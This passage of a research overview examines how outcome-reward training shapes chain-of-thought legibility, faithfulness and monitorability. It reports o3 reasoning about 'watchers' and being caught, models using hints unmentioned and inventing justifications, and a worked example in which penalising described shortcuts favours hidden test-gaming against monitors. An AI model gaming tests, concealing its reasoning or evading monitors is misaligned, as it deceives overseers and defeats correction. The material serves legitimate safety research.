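
Suppose that shorter responses earn slightly higher scores. "Par?" gradually replaces the full sentence, and a mathematician could still guess what it means. Later the model also writes it before other quick tests, such as whether a number is divisible by 3, because the situations are similar and training on one affects the other. After thousands of steps, "par?" means something like "stop and test this". A researcher who had read samples throughout training could have kept a glossary, but nothing in the finished model's text explains the word.

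Two experiments would help to show what "par?" does. The first deletes every "par?" and lets the model continue. If accuracy doesn't change, the word was probably left over from training and had no function. The second replaces the word with a plain sentence. If accuracy survives the replacement but not the deletion, the word carried content that ordinary language can express. If accuracy drops in both experiments, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may simply depend on its usual wording.

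### Chinese and English in one chain of thought

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. Li and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in ten models, using MATH-500 problems in both languages. They ignored formulas, which look the same in either. The table shows six of the models on the Chinese problems:

| Model | Main kind of training | Problems with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
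|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Examples and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR and language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

The reasoning models almost never switched languages on English problems, so the mixing was mostly English appearing in Chinese reasoning. Li and colleagues attribute the mixing to RLVR but call that claim preliminary, because the models also differ in other parts of their training.

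Contrary to the expected pattern, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which had no reward for keeping to one language, switched languages on fewer problems than R1, which had one. Li and colleagues suspect this is because their sampling method always took the most likely token, which would hide occasional switches. The comparison also depends on the measure, since R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens in the other language, making R1 more consistent by that measure.

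In a separate small model, language mixing increased during training. Responses that mixed languages succeeded more often than single-language responses in the same group, so GRPO made them more probable. This fits the argument for drift, though mixing could have accompanied good solutions without improving them.

To test whether mixing languages improves a model's answers, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when the question was in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH-500 but rose on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. They acknowledge that a hard ban may do damage by itself, because it forces the model away from its most likely word partway through its reasoning.

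In their other, gentler intervention, they trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether a switch would help, and used it to block some switches and force others. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the entrance examination, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 across different splits of the problems. Some switches apparently help a little and others hurt.

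The examples suggest several possible causes of language switching. "Undefined" takes one token, while each of two Chinese equivalents takes two and is more ambiguous, so switching to English saves a token and is more precise. In other cases, the model writes "wait a minute" or "Final Answer" in English within Chinese text, perhaps because its fine-tuning examples contained those phrases. The model also sometimes changes language altogether when it gets stuck on a hard problem, and often still fails to solve it.

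### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek's remedy for mixing in R1 was a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of target-language words in the CoT}}{\text{number of words in the CoT}}$$

DeepSeek added this score, the share of words in the right language, directly to the other rewards. A chain of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language scores 0.95. Mixing languages this much would increase the average reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. For a single word in the wrong language, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points.

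GRPO changes this balance because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct, 15 are entirely in English, and one has 1% Chinese words. The mixed response's reward is only 0.01 lower, but the standard deviation is so small that its advantage is −3.87, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. If half of the 16 answers were wrong, the same 0.01 would change a response's advantage by only about 0.02. The language reward therefore strongly penalizes slight mixing on questions where the responses otherwise score alike, but has little effect where accuracy varies.

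*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of the reward on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during reinforcement learning without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer the more readable text. Li and colleagues cite the loss as a sign that mixing languages helps reasoning, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one small model and appeared only in coding.

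The formula also addresses only one kind of unreadable text, the kind that contains words from outside the target language. If the target language is English, a shorthand made of English words gets the full reward, even if the words no longer have their usual meanings.

### Strange vocabulary in o3

OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, used English words in unusual ways. OpenAI researchers describe some of these uses in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, beyond what the task itself describes. They compared versions of the model from different points in its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training.

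The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early in training, but it used these words more as training went on, and they more often referred to a grader or monitor outside the scenario. In one test where the instructions forbade code, the model considered whether it would be caught and wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation".

The researchers had to read extensively by hand to find such terms. Comparing word frequencies with those in ordinary web text can reveal outliers such as "disclaim" and "overshadows", which sometimes appeared in degenerate reasoning. But "watchers" is a normal word, and readers may think they understand it. The same happened with the name of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR, which evaluates AI models, noted that GPT-5 sometimes correctly wrote that it was being tested but wrongly named other organisations, such as Redwood,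 as the source of the test. The OpenAI researchers think this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to write "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. The meaning of "par?" widened in a similar way.

In the LessWrong discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours*, one writer quotes o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and doubts that this could be more efficient than English, since it repeats a word. On this view, the text drifted because nothing kept it close to a human style. Another commenter compares o3's reasoning before safety training to the notes on their own phone, written in a shorthand that evolved over time and that nobody else could read. The two descriptions may apply to different text. OpenAI examined a stage before safety training, so the output reward may not have caused every oddity in the released model.

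### Whether illegible passages help

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used an AI judge to rate the reasoning of 14 models. Many of those trained on outcomes wrote passages that the judge rated illegible, followed by clear final answers. This happened more often on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the illegible parts helped the model answer, although accuracy may also have fallen because deleting text left gaps in the argument.

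However, across repeated attempts at the same question, legibility did not correlate with success. If strange text were a more effective way to reason, we would expect the stranger attempts to succeed more often. A later rerun with R1 on a different hosting service found much less illegible text and higher accuracy, so technical faults in the original hosting may explain part of the first result.

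Odd notation sometimes accompanies strong performance. Jiao and colleagues cite the ARC Prize Foundation's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved puzzle games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented. This doesn't show that the shorthand was necessary, since nobody compared it with the same plans in plain English.

### Penalties for length

R1-Zero's reward had no term for length, and its responses grew longer, so pressure to save tokens can't explain much of its mixed language. Long responses cost money to generate, however, and many developers now penalise them. The simplest version subtracts a fixed price $\lambda$ for each token from the reward for a correct answer:

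$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda L$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the number of tokens. Suppose that a model could settle at any of four average lengths, with these results:

| Tokens | Accuracy | Reward at 0.02 per 1,000 tokens | Reward at 0.05 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 72% | 0.68 | **0.62** |
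| 4,000 | 80% | **0.72** | 0.60 |
| 8,000 | 84% | 0.68 | 0.44 |

Without a length penalty, the longest responses get the highest reward. With the smaller penalty, the reward is highest at 4,000 tokens. With the larger penalty, it is highest at 2,000 tokens, where accuracy is 12 points lower than for the longest responses. Longer responses raise the reward only while the gain in accuracy outweighs the added penalty.

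The model can also keep all its steps and write each one more briefly. If abbreviations cut the 4,000 tokens to 3,000 with no loss of accuracy, the reward under the lower penalty per token rises from 0.72 to 0.74. A length penalty therefore pushes the writing toward abbreviation, while the argument for drift alone gives no reason to expect change in a particular direction.

*Kimi k1.5* (2025), by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a penalty that compares each response with others to the same question:

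$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{L_i - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Each response gets a length score $\lambda_i$, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response receives $\lambda_i$, while a wrong one receives it only if it is negative, so short wrong answers earn no bonus. This counteracts the bias in GRPO that favours long wrong answers. The scale is relative to the group, so if all responses have between 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, those ten tokens affect the score as much as a difference of thousands would in another group. Moonshot AI phased in the penalty because it slowed learning at the start.

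*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) lets users choose the output length. The prompt includes a target length $n^*$, and training subtracts $\alpha\,|n^* - L|$ from the reward, where $L$ is the actual length and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model therefore loses reward for writing too little as well as too much.

### What shortening removes

A penalty removes some repetition that readers are better off without, such as R1's repeated checks of what "half that much" means. But it also favours leaving out any step that the model can do without writing it down. In the problem about $b$-eautiful integers, a strong model might go straight from $s(s-1) = x(b-1)$ to "$b-1$ needs four prime factors" without losing anything, but a weaker reader could no longer check how the second follows from the first.

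Roytburg and colleagues measured how useful reasoning is to such a reader. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave growing portions of each correct chain to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which had to finish the problem. A chain's transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy over all portions. A chain that only states the answer at the end would score poorly, because most portions would contain nothing useful.

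OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, and wrote fairly concisely, but it ranked eleventh for transfer utility. Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote the shortest chains, with 686 tokens on average, and ranked seventh. Nvidia's OpenReasoning model wrote 5,716 tokens on average and ranked second. Across models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, and adjusting for length barely changed it.

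Longer chains have more room to reveal the answer early. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only the part of each chain before the correct answer first appeared. The ranking stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

The trade-off is not strict, since Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 were also among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third. The 12 models also differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a length penalty. Isolating the effect would require training the same model with and without the penalty and giving both sets of reasoning to weaker readers.

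### Training with a weaker partner

Training with a weaker model is one way to keep reasoning usable. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model writes solutions and a weaker one learns to tell sound solutions from misleading ones, so the strong model has to write solutions that the weaker one can check. In Tandem RLVR, a method from Jiao and colleagues, the weaker model helps write the solution. The method builds on work by West and colleagues, who used a weaker partner on grade-school problems and found that the trained model wrote with less jargon.

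Tandem RLVR starts with two identical copies of a model. Training updates one, called the senior, and leaves the other, the junior, as it was. The two write each response together. At the start of every new word, a coin toss decides which of them writes next, and both see everything written so far. A program then checks the final answer, and GRPO updates the senior on the words that it wrote:

$$\sum_{t\,:\,\text{senior wrote } y_t} A\, \log \pi_{\text{senior}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

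$A$ is the advantage of the whole response. The junior's words affect the reward but contribute no gradient.

If the senior writes "par?", the junior may have to write the next word, and it has learned only the ordinary uses of that string. If the junior continues badly, the answer is more likely to be wrong, and the update makes "par?" less probable. The senior can't avoid this by writing every word itself, since its chance of writing ten in a row is about one in a thousand. A reward for the output alone can therefore favour readable reasoning.

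Letting control change only between words avoids two problems. If control could change only at the end of a sentence, the senior model could learn to write endless sentences and never hand over. If it could change after every token, the two models would interrupt each other in the middle of words.

Jiao and colleagues compared the method with ordinary GRPO on four sets of competition and quantitative problems. In the joint test, the senior and the junior took turns writing one line each.

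| Measure | GRPO | Tandem RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Solved within four attempts, alone | 55.6% | 54.9% |
| Solved within four attempts, with the junior | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| Junior's average surprise per token (nats) | 0.129 | 0.118 |
| Training time | 7.8 hours | 9.4 hours |

The second-to-last row is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the junior assigns to each token of the senior's reasoning. A lower value means more predictable text. The model trained with GRPO overused headings, bold labels and horizontal lines, while the tandem-trained model overused phrases that connect one step to the next.

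The gains are modest. Each accuracy figure has a standard error above 2 points, and on the AIME both models' reasoning was equally predictable to the junior. Part of the difference in predictability also comes from shorter training, because the selected tandem model had trained for 120 steps and the GRPO model for 200. After 120 steps, the GRPO model's reasoning was slightly more predictable (0.114) than the tandem model's, though the GRPO model solved fewer problems. Tandem training took about twice as long per step.

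Predictability to a copy of the original model is also a narrow kind of readability. Jiao and colleagues point out that the pair could succeed because the senior corrects the junior's mistakes, without the junior using the senior's reasoning at all. They did not test whether people found the text easier to follow. They suggest training with a range of juniors, including some matched to particular levels of human skill.

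## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A reader learns little from a clear derivation if the model took its answer from somewhere else, such as a memorised result or a hint in the question. A reward for the final answer is the same whether or not the model used the derivation to reach it.

### Three properties in one multiplication

Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought states what in fact produced the answer. Causal importance is the degree to which changing the chain of thought changes the answer. Verifiability, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use the word, means that the steps are explicit and reliable enough to lead an outside reader to the same answer. (The "verifiable" in RLVR refers only to the final answer.)

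Each property can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the question is 17 × 6.

- **A note in the prompt gives the answer as 102.** Without the note, the model wrongly writes 7 × 6 = 48 and answers 108. With the note, it writes "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42, total 102", because 42 fits the note. Changing the 42 back to 48 would change the answer.
- **There is no note, and the model has already added 60 and 42 internally before it writes anything.** It then writes the same line as above. If someone deletes the line, it still answers 102.
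- **There is no note, and the model writes only "tens first, then the rest".** That is what it does, and it gets the answer wrong without this reminder. A reader who has only those words cannot reach 102.

| Case | Faithful | Causally important | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in the prompt | no | yes | yes |
| Answer computed beforehand | yes | no | yes |
| Bare reminder | yes | yes | no |

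The model writes identical text in the first two cases, so nobody could tell them apart by reading it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) makes a similar division using information theory, for a prompt $P$, a chain of thought $C$ and an answer $A$. The chain is sufficient if little uncertainty about the answer remains once the chain is known, so that $H(A \mid C)$ is low. It is complete if the prompt then adds almost no information about the answer, $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. It is necessary if the answer depends causally on it. Sufficiency is close to verifiability, and necessity is causal importance. Completeness covers only part of faithfulness, because a chain that never mentions the note is still complete if the note affects the answer only through the written 42.

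### How researchers test for them

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. A language model usually does this checking. The test can detect only the influence of the hint that the researchers planted. Turpin and colleagues ran such a test in 2023. According to the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, which changed the final answer but wasn't mentioned in any of the chains. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, list hints used since then, including a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, a tag in the question's formatting that contains the answer, and black squares beside the right option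 in the worked examples.

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting, corrupting or replacing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 within one family of models. According to a replication, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they found that among models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the one with 13 billion depended most on its reasoning. As the replication's title suggests, the test partly measures how easy the question is for the model, because a strong model that can answer unaided keeps its answer when the reasoning is removed.

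To measure verifiability, researchers have a second model read the reasoning and try to reach the same answer. They have to remove the answer from the text first, or the second model could copy it.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

The best-known hint experiment on reasoning models comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

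Chen and colleagues also tracked faithfulness during training with a reward for outcomes. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that faithfulness rose at first and then levelled off well short of complete. This suggests that more of the same training would not fix the problem. Even so, reasoning models mention hints more often than the ordinary models they come from, according to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

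In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to follow them, but the review reports that they did not become more likely to mention doing so. Exame adds that they often wrote false justifications for the answers instead. (This is an extreme case of a misspecified reward, a score that a model can raise through behaviour its designers did not want.)

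Under GRPO, a reward of this kind does not push the model toward mentioning the hint if responses that mention it are as likely to earn the reward as those that don't. The push could be negative if openly weighing the hint sometimes leads the model to reject it. Suppose that 8 of 16 responses mention the hint and 4 of those follow it, while 6 of the other 8 follow it. The advantages of the responses that mention the hint then sum to −2.07, which is a net push against mentioning it.

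Models also leave hints unmentioned when they are rewarded only for correct answers. Jia and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic questions that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The model's accuracy levelled off near 75%, about what it would score by copying every guess. It followed wrong guesses increasingly often during training and seldom mentioned them. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints in testing. Among the responses that followed a hint, the share that mentioned it fell as training progressed. This decline cannot be a learned habit of concealing hints, because the training contained no hints.

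Much newer models show similar gaps. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model is also given material that reveals the user's politics. A chain of thought counted as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention a preference once and then argue for it without writing that it is tailoring the answer.

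All 15 models recorded the decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the material arrived through a tool, such as an email search, than when the same words were in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. A second judge model found more open chains for every model but the same overall pattern, so the differences are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

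### What a missing hint shows

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating chains of thought as explanations of how a model works, and found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using them did so. Zaman and Srivastava, whose title is a reply to that paper, argue in a paper published at the ACL conference in July 2026 that a hint test does not distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A network does many computations at once, so a description a few paragraphs long has to leave some out.

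One study ran hint tests on three small Llama and Gemma models. At least 80% of the chains were unfaithful by the usual criterion because they didn't mention the hint. The researchers then replaced each of those chains with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and for one model and hint type it did so in 60%. In a second test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step whose removal changed the answer. Many chains therefore affected the answer even though they never mentioned the hint.

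Their third argument separates the hint's two routes to the answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the chains that the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added to the question but the model's chain is still the one it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is the change when the question has no hint but the chain is replaced with the one the model wrote after seeing it. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, so the hint had shaped the reasoning steps even though the chains never mentioned the professor. When the hint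 was a formatting tag containing the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, which is consistent with the model copying the answer and then writing reasoning to support it.

Another of their measurements is less convincing. They sampled many responses to each hinted question and computed the chance that at least one of $k$ chains mentions the hint. For Gemma with the professor's hint, this chance rose steadily to almost 90% at $k = 16$, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But it would rise with $k$ for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If each chain independently mentions it 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 does is $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or 89%. At that rate, a monitor that reads one chain per answer would still miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava also point out that the curve stayed nearly flat for the other two kinds of hint, but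 each chain may have been much less likely to mention those.

The judge model was unreliable on individual chains. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it marked only 31% of all the chains that mentioned the hint. The first two tests led to the same conclusions when repeated on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

Even if the objection is right, 25% and 39% are still the rates at which the two models reported a hint they had used. But they can't be read as the share of chains that are faithful, and they don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up the other 75% after settling on an answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested neither model, so their data can't be used to correct the figures. False justifications are harder to excuse as incomplete, because a model can give a shortened account of its computation without inventing arguments.

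How much the omissions matter depends on what the reasoning is used for. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, not whether it includes everything that influenced a decision. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory. But incomplete reasoning is no more useful than unfaithful reasoning to someone who wants to know whether a particular email influenced an answer.

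### Forty tasks with and without reasoning

Qinan Yu, Tartaglini and their colleagues at Stanford (not the group behind *DAPO*) measured how causal importance and verifiability change during RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic exercises that programs can score. Each task had 20,000 training examples, and the model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

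For causal importance, they cut the chain after each of its $T$ tokens and made the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability of its original answer after $k$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near zero means the model was about as sure of its answer at the start of the chain as at the end. However, the score is also low when the model finds the answer in the first tenth of the chain and spends the rest checking it, even though the first tenth was essential. R1's long cycles of rechecking would lower its score in this way.

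In the verifiability test, GPT-4o-mini read each chain of reasoning twice with the answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The chain scored 1 if GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times. Yu and colleagues call this measure permissive because a chain can score 1 even with steps missing.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Verifiability fell on 17. On small sudoku puzzles, the trained model wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers by making sure each row, column and square contained every digit once. A Llama model trained on another number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions.

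When the same model was then trained to answer without reasoning, it was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the reasoning model on tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15. On tasks where either score was higher, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning therefore had little effect on the answers mainly in tasks the model could learn without it.

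Causal importance and verifiability rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. If the model already wrote useful reasoning on a task before training, it tended to keep doing so. The correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for verifiability. GRPO's length bias does not seem to cause the uninformative reasoning, because Dr. GRPO, which is designed to remove that bias, produced equally uninformative text on the five tasks where it was tested.

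On the hardest level of MATH problems, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and verifiability from 0.23 to 0.42. An example from Yu and colleagues shows that a better score does not guarantee a correct derivation. The problem asks for the area where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The trained model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, whose area is also 4.5. The derivation is wrong, but a second model could easily get the right answer from this text.

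A few examples of good reasoning before RLVR made a large difference. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks with scores near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions to them. They fine-tuned a model on the reasoning alone, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it with the usual reward:

| Example solutions | Causal importance after RLVR | Verifiability after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
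| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and mostly reached 50 to 63% with them. This resembles the priming experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, in which the model needed to have a few habits before a reward could strengthen them. The examples also taught the model methods for solving the tasks, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from a clearer style.

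### Early gains that depend on the training data

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied what drives the initial rise before the plateau that Chen and colleagues found. They used Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, both of which already wrote long chains of thought. They trained each with GRPO for 800 steps on different kinds of data, rewarding only accuracy and format. A monitor model then read the chains for signs of planted hints and other influences. The score is the share of influenced responses that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced responses that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one with shares of 80% and 90% scores 0.72.

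| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column probably overstates the gains from the early steps somewhat, because it takes the best of several noisy measurements and the later column starts from that peak. This bias less easily explains the differences between kinds of data. Prompts with explicit instructions helped most, even when they came last. Another 600 steps on such prompts raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring a higher score, and in some domains one rose as the other fell.

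Xiong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that RLVR makes outputs less varied, and a narrower set of reasoning patterns is easier to monitor. On medical questions, the correlation between entropy, a measure of that variety, and the score was −0.82 across versions of the smaller model. The second involves attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. Scores were higher when the reasoning and the answer drew more on the prompt, and lower when the answer drew more on the reasoning. Both explanations rest on correlations across saved versions of a model, and other changes over the 800 training steps could account for those correlations.

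The second pattern suggests that part of the gain comes from how the test is designed. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that attends closely to its prompt is more likely to repeat them, whether or not its answer depends on what it writes. Xiong and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of monitorability. As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain and measured whether the answer changed too. The results agreed well with the hint test for Qwen3-4B but less consistently for the smaller model.

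Jia and colleagues found a steady decline on mathematics, whereas Xiong and colleagues found an early rise. Their different starting points may explain this, since Jia and colleagues began with an ordinary instruction-tuned model that had no training in long reasoning. Jia and colleagues avoided the decline by letting only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates. With this change, about 90% of the responses that followed a wrong hint still contained the hint in their reasoning. The model followed wrong hints about as often as before, and its accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

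### Why difficulty matters

The same reward can make a model depend on its written reasoning for hard problems but not for easy ones. Suppose that 8 of 16 attempts contain real working and 8 contain only filler. On a hard problem, 6 of the attempts with working succeed and all the others fail. The net push on the working is then +6.2, and training makes it more common. On an easy problem, 6 of the 8 attempts in each group succeed, so the net push is zero.

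A problem can also become easy during training. The update raises the probability of the answer's tokens, even in lucky attempts with filler, so the model gradually learns to go straight from the question to the answer. If 5 of the 8 filler attempts succeed, the push on the working drops from 6.2 to 1.1. A model trained on twenty thousand examples of one kind of puzzle has a good opportunity to learn this, which may be why so much of the reasoning on ReasoningGym became idle. Competition problems vary too much for this to work as well.

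Problems far beyond the model's ability bring no such benefit. If all 16 attempts fail, GRPO gives no training signal, and if there is a hint, following it is the model's best chance of a right answer. Xiong and colleagues found lower scores on harder test questions and suggest that the models relied on hints for these questions without describing how they used them. The smaller model averaged 0.21 after training on problems it rarely solved, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. So a model should rely most on its written reasoning for problems it can solve only by writing out its working.

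*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which monitoring failed even though the model demonstrably needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. The model therefore cannot have written those chains merely to justify an answer it already had. They may be more like "tens first, then the rest", a note the model needs but that tells a reader too little.

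## What happens when the reasoning itself is scored

Rewarding only the final answer leaves much of the reasoning unconstrained, so an obvious remedy is to score the reasoning too. Developers already do this in small ways, as when DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. The result depends largely on whether the model can get a higher score while still writing down what it is doing.

### Two parts of one reward

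For a rollout with chain of thought $c$ and final output $o$, suppose the total reward is a sum of two parts:

$$R(c,o) = R_{\text{out}}(o) + R_{\text{CoT}}(c)$$

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use this split to predict, before any training, whether the reasoning will stay monitorable, meaning that a reader can still use it to tell what the model is doing. They assume that the reasoning is informative at the start, because current models think in ordinary language and tend to write out the critical steps of a hard problem. The CoT reward then acts on the words, while the output reward acts on the computation behind them. They sort pairs of rewards into three classes:

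- The rewards conflict if text that earns a high CoT reward cannot describe the computation that a high output reward requires.
- They are independent ("orthogonal" in the paper) if some text earns a high CoT reward and also describes that computation accurately.
- They are aligned if writing text with a high CoT reward forces the model into computation that raises the output reward as well.

Suppose a model writes programs and earns 1 when a program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time. A shortcut that satisfies the tests without solving the problem passes 90% of the time if the model plans it in writing and 80% if it doesn't. The table gives the average total reward under three different CoT rewards:

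| CoT reward | Honest attempt | Shortcut, described | Shortcut, not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | **0.9** | 0.8 |
| −0.7 for describing the shortcut | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.8** |
| +0.2 for writing in capitals | 0.5 | **1.1** | 1.0 |

The penalty in the second row conflicts with the output reward. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because that lowers only the middle column. The honest attempt still scores 0.3, while the undescribed shortcut scores 0.8. The penalty would favour honesty only if the shortcut were so hard to carry out without writing it out that it passed less than 30% of the time.

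The bonus for capitals is independent of the output reward. It adds 0.2 to every option, so the model still prefers the shortcut and still describes it. An independent reward therefore leaves bad behaviour visible but does not remove it.

An example of an aligned pair is a reward of 1 for the correct answer to 17 × 6 and a bonus of 0.5 for a chain of relevant, correct steps. If such steps lead to the right answer 95% of the time and filler does so 40% of the time, the average total rewards are 1.45 and 0.40. The output reward alone favours the steps, and the bonus widens the gap. Scores for correct steps, like those that Lightman and colleagues studied, are also aligned with the output reward as long as the judge is reliable.

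R1's language-consistency reward is close to independent, since a model can write almost any derivation in one language. R1's harmlessness reward, which also covered the reasoning, is harder to classify, because it could conflict with the helpfulness reward if the most helpful answer needed reasoning that the harmlessness model scored low.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the scheme on two tasks. In one, the model tracks the state of a coin through a series of flips, and a monitor model looks for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model puts a backdoor into code, and the monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor. They trained models with various CoT rewards, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learns from feedback in its context. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the independent and aligned ones.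 One conflicting reward, a length penalty in the coin task, led the model to abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking.

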